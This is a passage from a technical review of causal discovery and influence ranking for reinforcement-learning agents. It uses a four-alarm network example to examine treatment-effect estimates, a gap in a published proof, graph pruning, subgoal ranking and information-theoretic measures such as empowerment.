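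The data needed to correct for multiple tests grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Suppose clearing one alarm reduces another from 5 to 4 per cent of steps. A single test needs about 6,700 independent treated steps and as many untreated ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level by 306 to correct for 306 tests raises the requirement to about 18,000 of each, less than three times as many. Larger effects need far less data. But Cai and colleagues' algorithm re-estimates every pair as new experience arrives, and each re-estimate is another chance for a false arrow to appear. An agent that updates its graph this often needs a stricter cut-off, or a rule that an effect must persist over several updates.

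### The cost of acting at random

The agent takes IBD's 32,000 steps only once, which are about a tenth of the 300,000 steps that Liu and colleagues used to train each agent. In a simulator, IBD's steps take two to three minutes on one processor core. On a real network, each step could require a technician's visit or a device restart, and most random actions would be wasted on alarms that are off. Some would do harm, because restarting a healthy device cuts off its users and delays the repair of the real fault. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that physical equipment needs a protocol for safe exploration, but they do not provide one.

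An operator can reduce the risk by randomising only between acceptable options. A coin toss can decide which of two active alarms to clear first when they look equally urgent, or whether to clear a non-urgent alarm now or at the next step. Sawarni and colleagues' design is similar, because the agent carries on with its task whether or not there is a review. These tosses have known probabilities, so the weighted estimators apply directly. However, the resulting estimates cover only the states where the operator was willing to toss the coin. For a dangerous alarm that nobody would leave on, the untreated outcome has to come from a simulator or a model.

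## Turning effects into a causal order and a graph

Each estimate so far concerns one pair of variables. An agent can combine the estimates into a graph because an intervention changes only the variable it sets and that variable's descendants. For example, clearing the login alarm cannot affect the communication alarm that triggered it. *Causal Discovery from Changes* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) applies the same rule to any local change in a system, which may alter the probabilities of the changed variable's descendants but not those of its ancestors or of unrelated variables.

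### From a table of effects to an order

In the four-alarm network, an operator who clears each alarm in turn and watches the next three steps will see these changes:

| Alarm cleared | Other alarms that change | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 |
| B | C | 1 |
| C | None | 0 |
| D | None | 0 |

Sorting the alarms by the last column, from highest to lowest, gives a causal order. If A is an ancestor of B, then A affects B and everything that B affects, so A has the higher count. Here A comes first and B second, with C and D in either order. D could also come before B, because neither affects the other.

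Sorting is less reliable when the table contains errors. If noise makes it look as if clearing C changes A, the effects run in a circle from A to B to C and back to A. Tian and Pearl's algorithm marks the relation between A and C as unknown in such a case. Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024), in *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, instead look for the order that best fits all the results together. They give each order the score

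$$\sum_{i \text{ before } j} \Big[(D_{ij} - \epsilon) + c\,d\,\mathbf{1}[D_{ij} > \epsilon]\Big]$$

where $D_{ij}$ measures how far intervening on $S_i$ shifts the distribution of $S_j$, $\epsilon$ is a cut-off, $d$ is the number of variables and $c$ is a positive constant. An order gains a large bonus for every clear effect that runs forwards. It loses a little for placing $S_i$ before $S_j$ when $S_i$ has no visible effect on $S_j$. One false effect of C on A would not change the result, because putting C first would sacrifice the bonuses for the effects of A and B on C.

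This score can also produce a good order before the agent has tried every alarm. Seeing that clearing B leaves A unchanged is evidence against putting B before A, even if the agent has never cleared A. In the four-alarm network, an arrow can point backwards only if the agent has tried neither of the alarms it connects. If the agent has tried each alarm with probability 0.5, the expected number of backward arrows is at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If that probability is 0.9, the expected number is at most 0.03. Both bounds assume that every effect on a descendant exceeds the cut-off.

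### Theorem 1 and the gap in its proof

Cai and colleagues base their order on the ATT. Their Theorem 1 is

$$S_i \text{ is an ancestor of } S_j \iff \big|C^{\text{ATT}}_{S_i \to S_j}\big| > 0$$

The proof from left to right starts by supposing that $S_i$ is an ancestor of $S_j$. An intervention forces the value of $S_i$, so $S_j$ changes too, and $S_j(I_i = 1) \neq S_j(I_i = 0)$. The absolute difference is therefore positive. Averaging over the treated cases gives

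$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|S_j(I_i{=}1) - S_j(I_i{=}0)|\;\big|\; I_i = 1\big] > 0$$

The proof ends there, but the theorem is about a different quantity:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[S_j(I_i{=}1) - S_j(I_i{=}0) \;\big|\; I_i = 1\big]\Big|$$

The proof uses the average size of the changes, while the theorem uses the size of the average change, in which increases and decreases can cancel. The theorem's quantity is therefore never larger than the proof's, and it can be zero when the proof's is positive.

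For example, suppose a mismatch alarm M comes on one step after exactly one of two alarms, P and Q, is on (an exclusive or, or XOR). Q is on at random half the time, and the operator clears P only when P is on.

| Q | M if the operator leaves P on | M if the operator clears P | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| On | 0 | 1 | +1 |

P is a direct cause of M, and clearing P changes M every time. These changes have an average size of 1, but the positive and negative ones cancel out, so the ATT is zero and the theorem wrongly implies that P is not an ancestor of M. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) uses a noisy version of this relation to show that ordinary observational methods can fail in the same way, because M is unrelated to either P or Q alone.

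An exact balance is unlikely in practice. The ATT is −0.40 and easy to detect if Q is on 30 per cent of the time, but only −0.04 if Q is on 48 per cent of the time, and noise could easily hide an effect that small. An agent that records Q can avoid this problem by estimating the effect separately for each value of Q. If nobody records Q and it is on exactly half the time, M is also on half the time whether or not P is cleared, so no experiment on P alone will reveal the connection.

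The proof also assumes that $S_j$ changes in every treated case, which is too strong because clearing A when it is already off changes nothing. A change in some of the treated cases is enough for the argument, but if an agent had cleared A only when it was already off, the ATT would be zero for every descendant of A.

### Repairing the theorem

The simplest repair is to assume the missing half of the theorem, that every variable has a non-zero average effect on each of its descendants among the treated cases. Tian and Pearl make a similar assumption called influentiality, and Chevalley and colleagues make one called interventional faithfulness. Both concern the descendant's whole distribution, not just its mean. This makes no difference for an on-off alarm, because the probability that it is on determines the whole distribution.

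The assumption is mild in some systems. Chevalley and colleagues show that in a linear system with coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution, exact cancellation has probability zero, given some conditions on the noise and the interventions. But real systems are not drawn at random, and *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* points out that engineering and evolution both favour systems that cancel disturbances. For instance, one gene may affect another directly while a third compensates and keeps the second stable. If the direct effect is 0.3 and the indirect path contributes 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3, the total effect is zero.

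An engineer may find it easier to check whether an intervention can push a descendant in only one direction. If clearing an alarm never causes another alarm to come on, none of the changes can cancel, and the quantity in the theorem equals the one in the proof. Cai and colleagues' simulated network meets this condition on average. Its causal links all have positive strengths, from 0.0001 to 0.0013, so an active alarm can only raise the rate of others. The method's success in that simulation is therefore little evidence that it would cope with cancellation. A real network with automatic backups might behave differently, since a fault can switch on equipment that suppresses other alarms.

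An agent can also find ancestors by chaining effects together. Suppose A affects C directly and through B, and the two paths cancel. The agent sees no effect of A on C, but it does see A affect B and B affect C, so it can still infer that A is an ancestor of C. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* proves that chaining finds every ancestor if each variable has a detectable effect on the children it can reach by only one path. Every variable with children has at least one such child. Chaining can therefore recover the causal order when paths cancel, but it doesn't help with the mismatch alarm, because there is only one path from P to M.

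### Testing the other half

The other half of the theorem is that if the ATT of $S_i$ on $S_j$ is non-zero, $S_i$ is an ancestor of $S_j$. If it were not an ancestor, an intervention that directly changes only $S_i$ would not change $S_j$, so the ATT would be zero. This holds for the true ATT, but a biased estimate can be non-zero even when $S_i$ is not an ancestor. The argument also fails if the action has side effects, such as restarting the device.

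It can also fail because of the agent's later actions. Suppose an agent in the four-alarm network clears B, and at the next step clears C if C is on and D otherwise. Clearing B makes C less likely to be on, so the agent clears D more often. The chance that D is still on after the second action is 0.10 × 0.35 = 3.5 per cent if the agent cleared B, compared with 0.37 × 0.35 = 13 per cent if it left B alone. The ATT of B on D is then about −0.09, although no arrow leads from B to D.

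The effect in this example passes through the agent's policy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) makes such paths explicit by drawing arrows from the environment's variables to the action and from the action to the variables. Cai and colleagues' graph has no node for the action, so an agent using it would have to either measure effects after one step or keep its later actions the same in both conditions.

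### Joint causes, hidden variance and short horizons

Some causes work only in combination. In Khorasani and colleagues' example, a player needs both wood and stone to make a pickaxe, so testing one item at a time may miss the effect of both. Their agent keeps the stone while it collects the wood, and then discovers that having both makes a pickaxe possible. This works because they assume that an item stays available once obtained.

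Clearing alarms has the opposite problem because it removes causes. If a shared fault always switches on two alarms together, and either is enough to trigger a third, each has an ATT of zero even though both are causes, because clearing one leaves the other to trigger the third. To detect their effect, an agent would have to clear both together or find moments when only one is on.

Even joint interventions do not reveal every cause. Khorasani and colleagues prove that their method can identify only "discoverable" parents, meaning those whose value affects the outcome in some situation the agent can reach. Suppose a door opens with either a key or a crowbar, but the crowbar is in a box that only the key unlocks. The agent never holds the crowbar without the key, so it cannot learn that the crowbar would also open the door.

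For variables that take more than two values, an intervention can change the spread without changing the mean. Switching off a temperature controller might let a room swing five degrees either side of its usual temperature instead of one. The average stays the same, so the ATT is zero. Comparing the full distributions would reveal the effect, and *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* suggests standard tests for this, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

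A short horizon misses distant descendants, as when A has no effect on C after one step. This contradicts Theorem 1 if the agent measures only one-step effects. The advantage is that a one-step effect can only come from a parent, because every arrow in Cai and colleagues' transition model takes exactly one step. In the four-alarm network, the non-zero one-step effects are A on B, A on D, and B on C, which are exactly the arrows in the true graph. The agent can find the remaining ancestors by following these arrows. Longer horizons produce extra arrows that the agent has to remove later.

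### Feedback loops

If alarms P and Q can trigger each other in turn, the summary graph has a loop, but the graph unrolled over time does not.

Clearing either alarm, P or Q, makes the other less likely, and Theorem 1 correctly identifies each as an ancestor of the other. But no causal order can put each before the other. The agent could treat P and Q as a single group and order the groups, but this would not help it choose which of the two to clear first. It could instead keep the graph drawn over time, which needs no order among the alarms. The true graph in Cai and colleagues' simulation has no loops, so their experiment does not test this case.

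### Criticism of detecting causes by intervention

Saremi (2020), in *A Critique on the Interventional Detection of Causal Relationships*, argues that an intervention can reveal a relationship that is not causal. For example, adding women to a population increases its size, but this is true by definition, because the size is the number of women plus the number of everyone else. An alarm network has the same problem if one of its state variables is the total number of active alarms. Clearing any alarm changes the total, so the agent will draw an arrow from every alarm to that variable. The designer can prevent this by leaving out variables that are calculated from others.

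Saremi also warns that interventions can create situations that never occur naturally. In a hypothetical example, an undiscovered gene becomes active only when two proteins are both abundant, but one protein normally keeps the other scarce. An experimenter who forces both to high levels activates the gene and finds a causal link that is real under intervention but plays no part in the normal system.

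This matters less when an agent uses the graph to predict the effects of its own actions, and more when it uses the same graph to predict what would happen if it did nothing, as Cai and colleagues' estimator does. The risk is greatest with joint interventions, which are the remedy for missed joint causes, because forcing several variables at once is more likely to produce an unnatural combination.

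### Why an order leaves surplus arrows

A causal order rules out arrows that point backwards but doesn't show which of the remaining arrows exist. An order of four variables allows six arrows. In the four-alarm network, the effects reduce these to four: A to B, A to C, A to D, and B to C. The true graph has only three, because A affects C only through B.

The same problem is larger in Cai and colleagues' simulation. The true graph has 94 arrows between 18 alarm types. In 126 pairs, one alarm type is an ancestor of the other, so a graph drawn from perfect knowledge of the ancestors would still have 32 surplus arrows. The order alone allows 153 arrows, of which 59 are surplus.

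Cai and colleagues remove surplus arrows by looking for the graph $G$ with the highest score:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i} \log p\big(S_i^t \mid \mathrm{Pa}(S_i^t)\big) - \alpha \lVert G \rVert_0$$

The first part is the log-likelihood, which measures how well each variable's parents predict its next value. The second part subtracts a penalty $\alpha$ for each arrow, where $\lVert G \rVert_0$ is the number of arrows. Adding a parent never worsens the best fit to past data, so without a penalty the surplus arrows would stay. The agent tries removing one arrow at a time, keeps the change if the score rises, and stops when no removal helps.

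In the four-alarm network, C depends only on whether B was on at the previous step, so also knowing A's state at that step doesn't improve the prediction of C. With unlimited data, removing the arrow from A to C would leave the likelihood unchanged and reduce the penalty by $\alpha$. If the arrow from B to C were removed, the model would predict a 37 per cent chance of C at every step, which would lower the log-likelihood by about 0.21 per step, or 205 over 1,000 steps.

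With finite data, a surplus arrow improves the fit slightly by matching noise, in this case by about 1 unit of log-likelihood on average. Suppose $\alpha$ is 3.5, which is about the penalty that the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard scoring rule, applies to one extra parameter with 1,000 steps. The surplus arrow from A to C would then remain only about 3 per cent of the time, and the true arrow from B to C would be kept.

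Weak arrows are harder to keep. Suppose a parent is on half the time and raises the chance of another alarm from 4 to 5 per cent. The improvement in fit then exceeds the BIC's penalty only after about 17,000 steps. With fewer steps, pruning will usually remove the arrow even though it is correct.

The penalty also has to suit the model. The BIC penalizes each parameter, by an amount that grows with the data, whereas Cai and colleagues' formula adds the same penalty $\alpha$ for each arrow. In a full probability table for on-off variables, every new parent doubles the number of parameters, so a tenth parent adds 512. A fixed penalty per arrow would then be far too small. It works better in a model like the one in their simulation, where each arrow has only a few parameters.

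### Theorem 2 and what it assumes

Cai and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that pruning can identify the true graph from observational data if the causal order is correct, there is enough data, faithfulness holds, and there are no hidden common causes. The proof uses a known property of the BIC called local consistency. With enough data, adding an arrow raises the score if the new parent improves the prediction and lowers it if the existing parents already contain the same information. Pruning can therefore remove each surplus arrow, and faithfulness ensures that the independences in the data match the graph.

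A hidden common cause can prevent this. Suppose unrecorded rain can trigger both B and C. If B comes on even though A was off, rain is a likely explanation, and it also makes C more likely. A's state therefore helps predict C even when B is known, so a surplus arrow from A to C may remain.

The gap in Theorem 1 also affects Theorem 2, which assumes the correct order. In the mismatch alarm example, pruning keeps the arrows from P and Q to M if both are candidate parents, because removing either one makes M unpredictable. But the ATT is zero for P, and also for Q if P is on half the time, so the agent may never propose those arrows, and pruning cannot add them. A safer procedure would start with every arrow the order allows, including those with no visible effect, and prune from there.

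The causal order is largely unnecessary in Cai and colleagues' model, because every parent in the transition equation comes from the previous step and so every arrow points forward in time. Under their assumptions, an agent could start with all 324 possible arrows from the 18 alarm types at one step to the 18 at the next and prune them using observations alone, even if there are feedback loops. Interventions become valuable when those assumptions fail. For example, unrecorded rain could make one alarm a good predictor of another, and pruning alone would keep a false arrow between them.

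The agent can also prune arrows by intervening. To test the arrow from A to C, it can clear B at the next step whether or not it clears A now. C then has a 10 per cent chance of coming on in both cases, so A has no effect on C except through B, and the agent can remove the arrow. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* tested a method of this kind on random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows. With strong interventions on any number of variables at once, the method made about four errors per graph. When the graphs contained paths whose effects cancelled, it still recovered most of the structure, while two rival methods that relied on observed independences made 15 to 19 errors.

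### The alternating algorithm

Cai and colleagues' agent doesn't wait for a finished graph before it starts to act. It alternates between choosing actions and revising the graph:

1. Use the current graph and state to build a causal mask, which removes some actions from the policy's choice.
2. Choose an action, observe the next state and the reward, and store them. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the episode ends.
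3. Estimate the ATT for every ordered pair of variables from the stored experience.
4. Use these effects to decide which variables are ancestors of which, and draw the arrows.
5. Prune the arrows that do not improve the score.
6. Update the policy from the stored experience and return to step 1 with the new graph.

If the graph wrongly contains an arrow from D to C, then D looks more influential than it is. The mask is more likely to leave D available, so the agent clears D more often and collects more evidence about it. If the transition model is otherwise accurate, the estimated effect shrinks towards zero and the arrow disappears.

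A missing arrow is more likely to persist. Without the arrow from A to B, A looks less influential, so the mask may remove it from the agent's choices. The agent then collects little new evidence about A. Even when the agent does clear A, the missing arrow shrinks the estimated effect.

A reversed arrow combines these problems. An agent that mistakes C for a cause of B will tend to clear C, the symptom, first and may lose the chance to test B. If noise adds enough reversed arrows to form a loop, step 4 cannot find a valid order. The algorithm doesn't specify a rule for this case, so an implementation would need one, such as Chevalley and colleagues' score.

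If the penalty in step 5 is too large, the agent prunes arrows for real but weak effects. Step 4 may find such an arrow again in every round, but step 5 removes it each time, so the graph used for the mask never contains it.

Neither theorem covers this whole cycle. Theorem 1 concerns exact effects and Theorem 2 assumes a correct order, but the agent has noisy estimates that depend on its previous graph. To weaken that dependence, the agent can choose some actions without the mask and use them to test arrows missing from the graph.

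## Ranking variables by influence

An operator with a causal graph and several active alarms still has to choose where to start. Ranking the alarms by influence would help, but "influence" can mean several things. An alarm may come early in the causal order, change many other alarms, or change the one alarm that the operator cares about most. It also matters whether the operator can do anything about the alarm. These questions have different answers even in the four-alarm network:

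| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which alarms come first causally? | A, then B before C, with D anywhere after A |
| Which alarms change the others most? | A, then B, with C and D tied at zero |
| Which alarms change C most? | B, then A, with D at zero |
| Which alarms can the operator change? | All four, if each has its own action |

Cai and colleagues rank alarms by causal order, not effect size. Their agent ignores alarms that are off, puts the rest in causal order and treats the first $K$ as possible root causes. It estimates an effect for every pair of alarms, but uses the estimates only to decide which alarms are ancestors of which. Effects of −0.70 and −0.01 therefore count the same if the agent accepts both as real.

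A causal order does not change with the units of measurement or with how often each alarm is on, but it is a weak guide to influence. The first two alarms in the order may be A and D, even though clearing D changes no other alarm and clearing B often prevents C. An alarm with no arrows could even come first.

Counting descendants avoids that problem, because an unconnected alarm has none. However, the count doesn't measure how strong each effect is, so an alarm that raises the chance of ten other alarms by 1 percentage point each would rank above one that raises the chance of a single alarm by 70 points.

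### Ranking the four alarms by effect size

A measure that includes strength is the sum of an alarm's absolute effects on the others. For the four-alarm network, we can add up the effects over the two steps after the operator clears an alarm:

| Alarm cleared | Effects when the alarm was on | Total | Total by ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 on B, 0.50 on D, 0.42 on C | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.60 on C | 0.60 | 0.27 |
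| C | None | 0 | 0 |
| D | None | 0 | 0 |

All the effects here are reductions, so clearing an active A prevents an average of 1.62 alarms over the next two steps. If clearing an alarm could also trigger others, taking absolute values would count that harm as influence, and the operator would need the signed total to choose an action.

The total also leaves out the cleared alarm itself. C has no influence on the other alarms, but if it is the only one on, the operator should clear it. Cai and colleagues' reward depends partly on the fraction of alarms that disappear at each step, so their agent also earns reward for clearing a symptom.

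A comes first by both totals, but this depends on choices that the word "influence" leaves open:

| What counts | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effects of active alarms over two steps | 1.62 | 0.60 | A |
| The same by ATE, if A is on at 2 per cent of steps | 0.03 | 0.07 | B |
| Only C, at either step | 0.42 | 0.60 | B |
| Only C, exactly two steps later | 0.42 | 0 | A |
| All effects, with C counting ten times as much | 5.40 | 6.00 | B |

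The order changes in the second row because A's ATE shrinks as A becomes rarer, whereas B still comes on by itself at a tenth of the steps when A was off. The two alarms tie when A is on 5 per cent of the time. The ATE is suitable for deciding which fault to design out of the network, because a fault that rarely occurs does little damage, but it is a poor guide to choosing between active alarms.

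The rows about C show how much the goal and the horizon matter. B triggers C after one step and A triggers it after two, so a measurement at exactly two steps misses B's effect. If C is a serious outage and the others are warnings, the operator may reasonably give C more weight. B moves ahead once C counts about 6.7 times as much as each of the others.

Units cause a similar problem when the variables are not all alarms. Suppose an active B also adds 5 milliseconds to the network's delay at the next step. Clearing B then removes 5 milliseconds, and clearing A removes 3.5 on average, because it prevents B 70 per cent of the time. If we add these effects to the totals, B leads by 5.60 to 5.12 when delay is measured in milliseconds, but A leads by 1.624 to 0.605 when it is measured in seconds.

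Dividing each change by the outcome's standard deviation would remove the units but give rare events more weight. A change of 1 percentage point in an alarm that is on 1 per cent of the time would count five times as much as the same change in an alarm that is on half the time. It is better to ask the operator how much each outcome matters, which turns the general ranking into a ranking for a chosen goal.

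### Ranking subgoals by their effect on a final goal

Khorasani and colleagues rank variables this way in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Causality (HRC). HRC is for tasks where the agent is rewarded only at the end, such as the game where a player needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe. Each item is a subgoal, with $X_i = 1$ once the player has it.

Because no single action sets a subgoal, the agent learns a policy for obtaining each item and treats following that policy until it succeeds as the intervention $do(X_i = 1)$. A subgoal is "controllable" if its policy succeeds with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. Extending an intervention from one action to a series of actions creates more chances for side effects. For example, a player who crosses the map to fetch stone may pick up wood on the way.

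The agent keeps a set of subgoals on which it experiments, and expands it in rounds:

1. Choose a controllable subgoal and add it to the set.
2. Play many games, achieving the subgoals in the set in random order.
3. Learn from these games which new subgoals have become reachable.
4. Train a policy for each of them, then return to step 1.

The rounds continue until the set includes the final goal. The ranking matters in step 1 because a poor choice makes the agent spend time on items it does not need.

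To rank the candidates, Khorasani and colleagues define the expected causal effect (ECE) of a set of subgoals $U$ on the final goal $X_n$, with another set $W$ held at zero:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{ECE}(U, W) = {} & \mathbb{E}\big[X_n^{t+\Delta} \mid do(X_U^t = 1),\, do(X_W^t = 0)\big] \\ & - \mathbb{E}\big[X_n^{t+\Delta} \mid do(X_U^t = 0),\, do(X_W^t = 0)\big]\end{aligned}$$

The control here is the opposite setting, so the formula compares having the wood with being unable to have it.

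The *causal effect rule* chooses the controllable subgoal with the largest estimated ECE, with $W$ empty. The agent estimates this effect in its learned causal model, not in the game. It runs the model for 20 steps with the subgoal fixed at 1, repeats this with the subgoal fixed at 0, and compares the results for the final goal. The ranking therefore depends on the accuracy of the learned graph.

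The *shortest path rule* is based on A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. The rule adds the distance to a subgoal to the estimated distance from there to the final goal, and chooses the subgoal with the lowest sum. Distance here reflects how many subgoals the agent must train and experiment on.

Which rule is better depends on how the requirements combine. If every item requires all of its parents, the agent needs every ancestor of the final goal, and the causal effect rule selects exactly those. If any one parent is enough, the agent needs only one route, so the causal effect rule may waste time on a second, while the shortest path rule follows only the shortest. Khorasani and colleagues also propose a hybrid rule that scores sets of subgoals together, but the number of sets grows quickly, and ten controllable subgoals form 1,023 possible sets.

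### What the cost bounds assume

Khorasani and colleagues compare how much training targeted and random choice require for $n$ subgoals. In their random graphs, each possible arrow exists with probability $c \log(n)/(n-1)$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1.

| Structure | Targeted choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with $b$ branches from each subgoal | At most of order $b \log^2 n$ | At least of order $b\,n^2$ |
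| Random graph | At most of order $n^{4/3 + 2c/3} \log n$ | At least of order $n^2$ |

A tree has only one path to the final goal. With 1,000 subgoals and three branches from each, that path is about six steps long, so a targeted agent needs about six rounds, while a random agent may need hundreds. Each round takes more work than the one before, because the agent has to achieve its earlier subgoals again in every game. The total work therefore grows with the square of the number of rounds.

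The proof for random choice in trees has a gap, because its calculation of the probability that the agent has already reached the goal includes only one order of choices for each number of rounds, although many are possible. The bound still holds if the goal is a leaf of a complete tree. At least half the subgoals are then leaves, and a random agent is equally likely to have reached any of them. By the time the agent has chosen a quarter of all the subgoals, the cost is already of order $b\,n^2$, and the probability that it has chosen the goal is at most one half.

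For random graphs, the advantage depends on how sparse the graph is. Ignoring constant factors, the targeted bound is lower once $n$ exceeds about 90 if $c = 0.5$, but only once $n$ exceeds about $10^{27}$ if $c = 0.9$. The targeted agent may still do better in smaller graphs, but the bounds do not guarantee it.

The bounds also assume that every ancestor of the final goal has a non-zero estimated effect. Theorem 1 of the alarm method makes a similar assumption about true effects, but this one is harder to satisfy because it concerns estimates. Wood alone does not make a pickaxe, so its estimated effect is zero unless the simulated player also obtains stone within the 20 steps. Early in training, the agent may not have discovered the last links to the goal, and it would then have no reason, based on its model, to prefer one subgoal to another.

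Avoiding non-ancestors also requires an assumption. If noise gives an irrelevant item the largest estimated effect, the causal effect rule will choose it. Khorasani and colleagues exclude this case in an appendix by assuming that the effects are estimated without error.

### How well HRC worked

On artificial graphs, Khorasani and colleagues found that both rules cost less than random choice at every size they tried, especially in sparse graphs. They then tested HRC on 2D-Minecraft, a simplified version of the video game in which the agent collects resources and crafts items. These are the average times that each method took to succeed in half its games:

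| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| HRC with the causal effect rule | 33.7 |
| HRC with random choice | 38.1 |
| OHRL, with useless subgoals removed by hand | 133.8 |
| HAC, which learns several levels of policy at once | 185.5 |
| HER, which learns from failed attempts by changing their goals | 249.1 |
| CDHRL, an earlier method that learns a graph of subgoals | 352.3 |

The ranking accounts for little of HRC's speed advantage over its rivals. It reduced the time by 12 per cent compared with random choice, and even the random version was more than three times as fast as the best rival. Most of the improvement must come from the rest of the method, including how it learns the graph. The theoretical advantage of targeted choice may become large only with more subgoals than this game has.

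Khorasani and colleagues compared their graph-learning method with SDI, which CDHRL uses. Their method made 12.3 errors per graph on average (6.0 missing arrows and 6.3 false ones), while SDI made 19.8 (4.2 missing and 15.6 false).

The new method therefore made fewer errors overall but missed more true arrows. A false arrow wastes some training, but a missing one can make an ancestor's estimated effect zero and break the assumption behind the bounds. Still, when Khorasani and colleagues hid 20 per cent of the environment's variables, the version that ranked variables lost only a little performance, less than the version that chose them at random.

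### Combining the effect with what the agent can reach

A large effect on the goal is of little use if the agent cannot bring it about. Herlau and Larsen (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, combine the two considerations by multiplying them. For an event $Z$ that may or may not happen during an episode, and a return $Y$, they calculate

$$\begin{aligned}\text{NIE} = {} & \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z{=}1, \pi_a] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z{=}0, \pi_a]\big) \\ & \times \big(P(Z{=}1 \mid \pi_b) - P(Z{=}1 \mid \pi_a)\big)\end{aligned}$$

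NIE, the natural indirect effect, is the part of an effect that passes through $Z$. The policy $\pi_a$ pursues the return, and $\pi_b$ tries to make $Z$ happen and then switches to $\pi_a$. The first factor measures how much better the agent does when $Z$ happens, and the second measures how much more often it can make $Z$ happen by trying.

In their example game, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. "The door is open" can score well on both factors. "The agent is one step from the goal" predicts success even better, but it is no easier to achieve than the goal itself, so its second factor is close to zero.

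The same idea can reverse the ranking of A and B for an operator who wants to prevent C. Suppose repairs to A work 90 per cent of the time and repairs to B work 30 per cent of the time. Attempting a repair then has an effect of 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.38 for A and 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18 for B, so A is the better choice even though B has the stronger effect on C.

Herlau and Larsen's first factor compares episodes in which $Z$ happened with episodes in which it did not, so a common cause can distort the comparison. In the four-alarm network, D is on 35 percentage points more often when B is on than when B is off. An operator who always clears B can keep it off 45 percentage points more often than one who leaves it alone. Multiplying the two differences gives 0.16, which makes clearing B look like a good way to prevent D, although clearing B has no effect on D.

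### Measures that see more than averages

All of these rankings compare averages, so they miss effects that leave the average unchanged. Measures from information theory detect any change in a variable's distribution. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is sure to happen has an entropy of 0.

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure an agent's influence by conditional mutual information. This is how much the uncertainty about a variable's next value falls, in a given state, once we know the agent's action:

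$$I(S_j'; A \mid S = s) = H(S_j' \mid s) - H(S_j' \mid s, A)$$

As the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, a robot arm can move an object on a table only when the arm touches it. The measure, known as causal action influence, is therefore zero until the arm makes contact. Seitzer and colleagues used it to reward the agent for finding states where it has influence, to choose exploratory actions and to decide which past experiences to learn from. All three uses greatly reduced the data needed for robotic manipulation tasks. *Causal-Aware Intelligent QoE Optimization for VR Interaction with Adaptive Keyframe Extraction* (Zhang, Yu and Tsang, 2025) uses the measure to guide exploration by an agent that allocates bandwidth and computing power in virtual reality.

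If A is on and the operator tosses a coin to decide whether to clear it, the action provides 0.40 bits of information about B at the next step and 0.21 bits about D. B therefore ranks above D, as it does by treatment effect (0.70 for B and 0.50 for D). If A is off, the action provides no information about either variable.

The two kinds of measure give different results when an effect does not show up in an average. In the earlier example of a temperature controller, the ATE of switching it off is zero. But if the room is always one degree from its usual temperature with the controller on and five degrees with it off, the size of the deviation shows which setting the agent chose. If the agent chose by tossing a coin, the mutual information is one bit. Mutual information also detects the influence of the valve whose opening and closing have effects that average to zero.

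A score in bits has no sign, so it does not show whether an action makes an event more or less likely. If a coin toss decides whether the agent acts, an action that raises the chance of an alarm from 10 to 80 per cent scores 0.40 bits, and so does one that lowers it from 80 to 10. Bits are also hard to translate into anything an operator values. A rise from 1 to 11 per cent scores 0.037 bits and a rise from 45 to 55 per cent only 0.007, although both add the same number of alarms.

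The score also depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the operator clears an active A 90 per cent of the time, the action provides only 0.16 bits of information about B, because it is easy to guess what the operator did. Like Liu and colleagues' sphere of influence, causal action influence shows which variables the agent can affect, but not how those variables affect each other.

### Empowerment and causal capacity

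Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, removes the dependence on the agent's habits by taking the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could achieve. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives the original definition for a sequence of $H$ actions:

$$\mathcal{E}_H(s) = \max_{p(a_0, \dots, a_{H-1})} I(A_0, \dots, A_{H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures potential influence. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) describes it as a property of the environment's structure, independent of the agent's current policy, and as a proxy for how prepared the agent is. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version for people who can observe the state as they act, and stresses that the maximum scores a state rather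 than predicting what a person will do.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose alarms stay on until the operator clears them and never trigger each other, and the operator can clear one or none at each step. With four active alarms, the operator can reach five different states in one step, so empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. With one active alarm it is 1 bit, and with none it is 0. An agent that sought empowerment would therefore prefer a broken network with many active alarms to a working one with none.

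The score also describes the state as a whole, so it doesn't show which alarm matters. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a "sensor" that selects which parts of the state count. With a sensor on C alone, empowerment measures how much the operator can influence C, but not whether A or B provides that influence.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler measure that does not require a model of each action. Causal capacity is the entropy of the next state when the agent acts at random:

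$$C(s) = H(S' \mid S = s)$$

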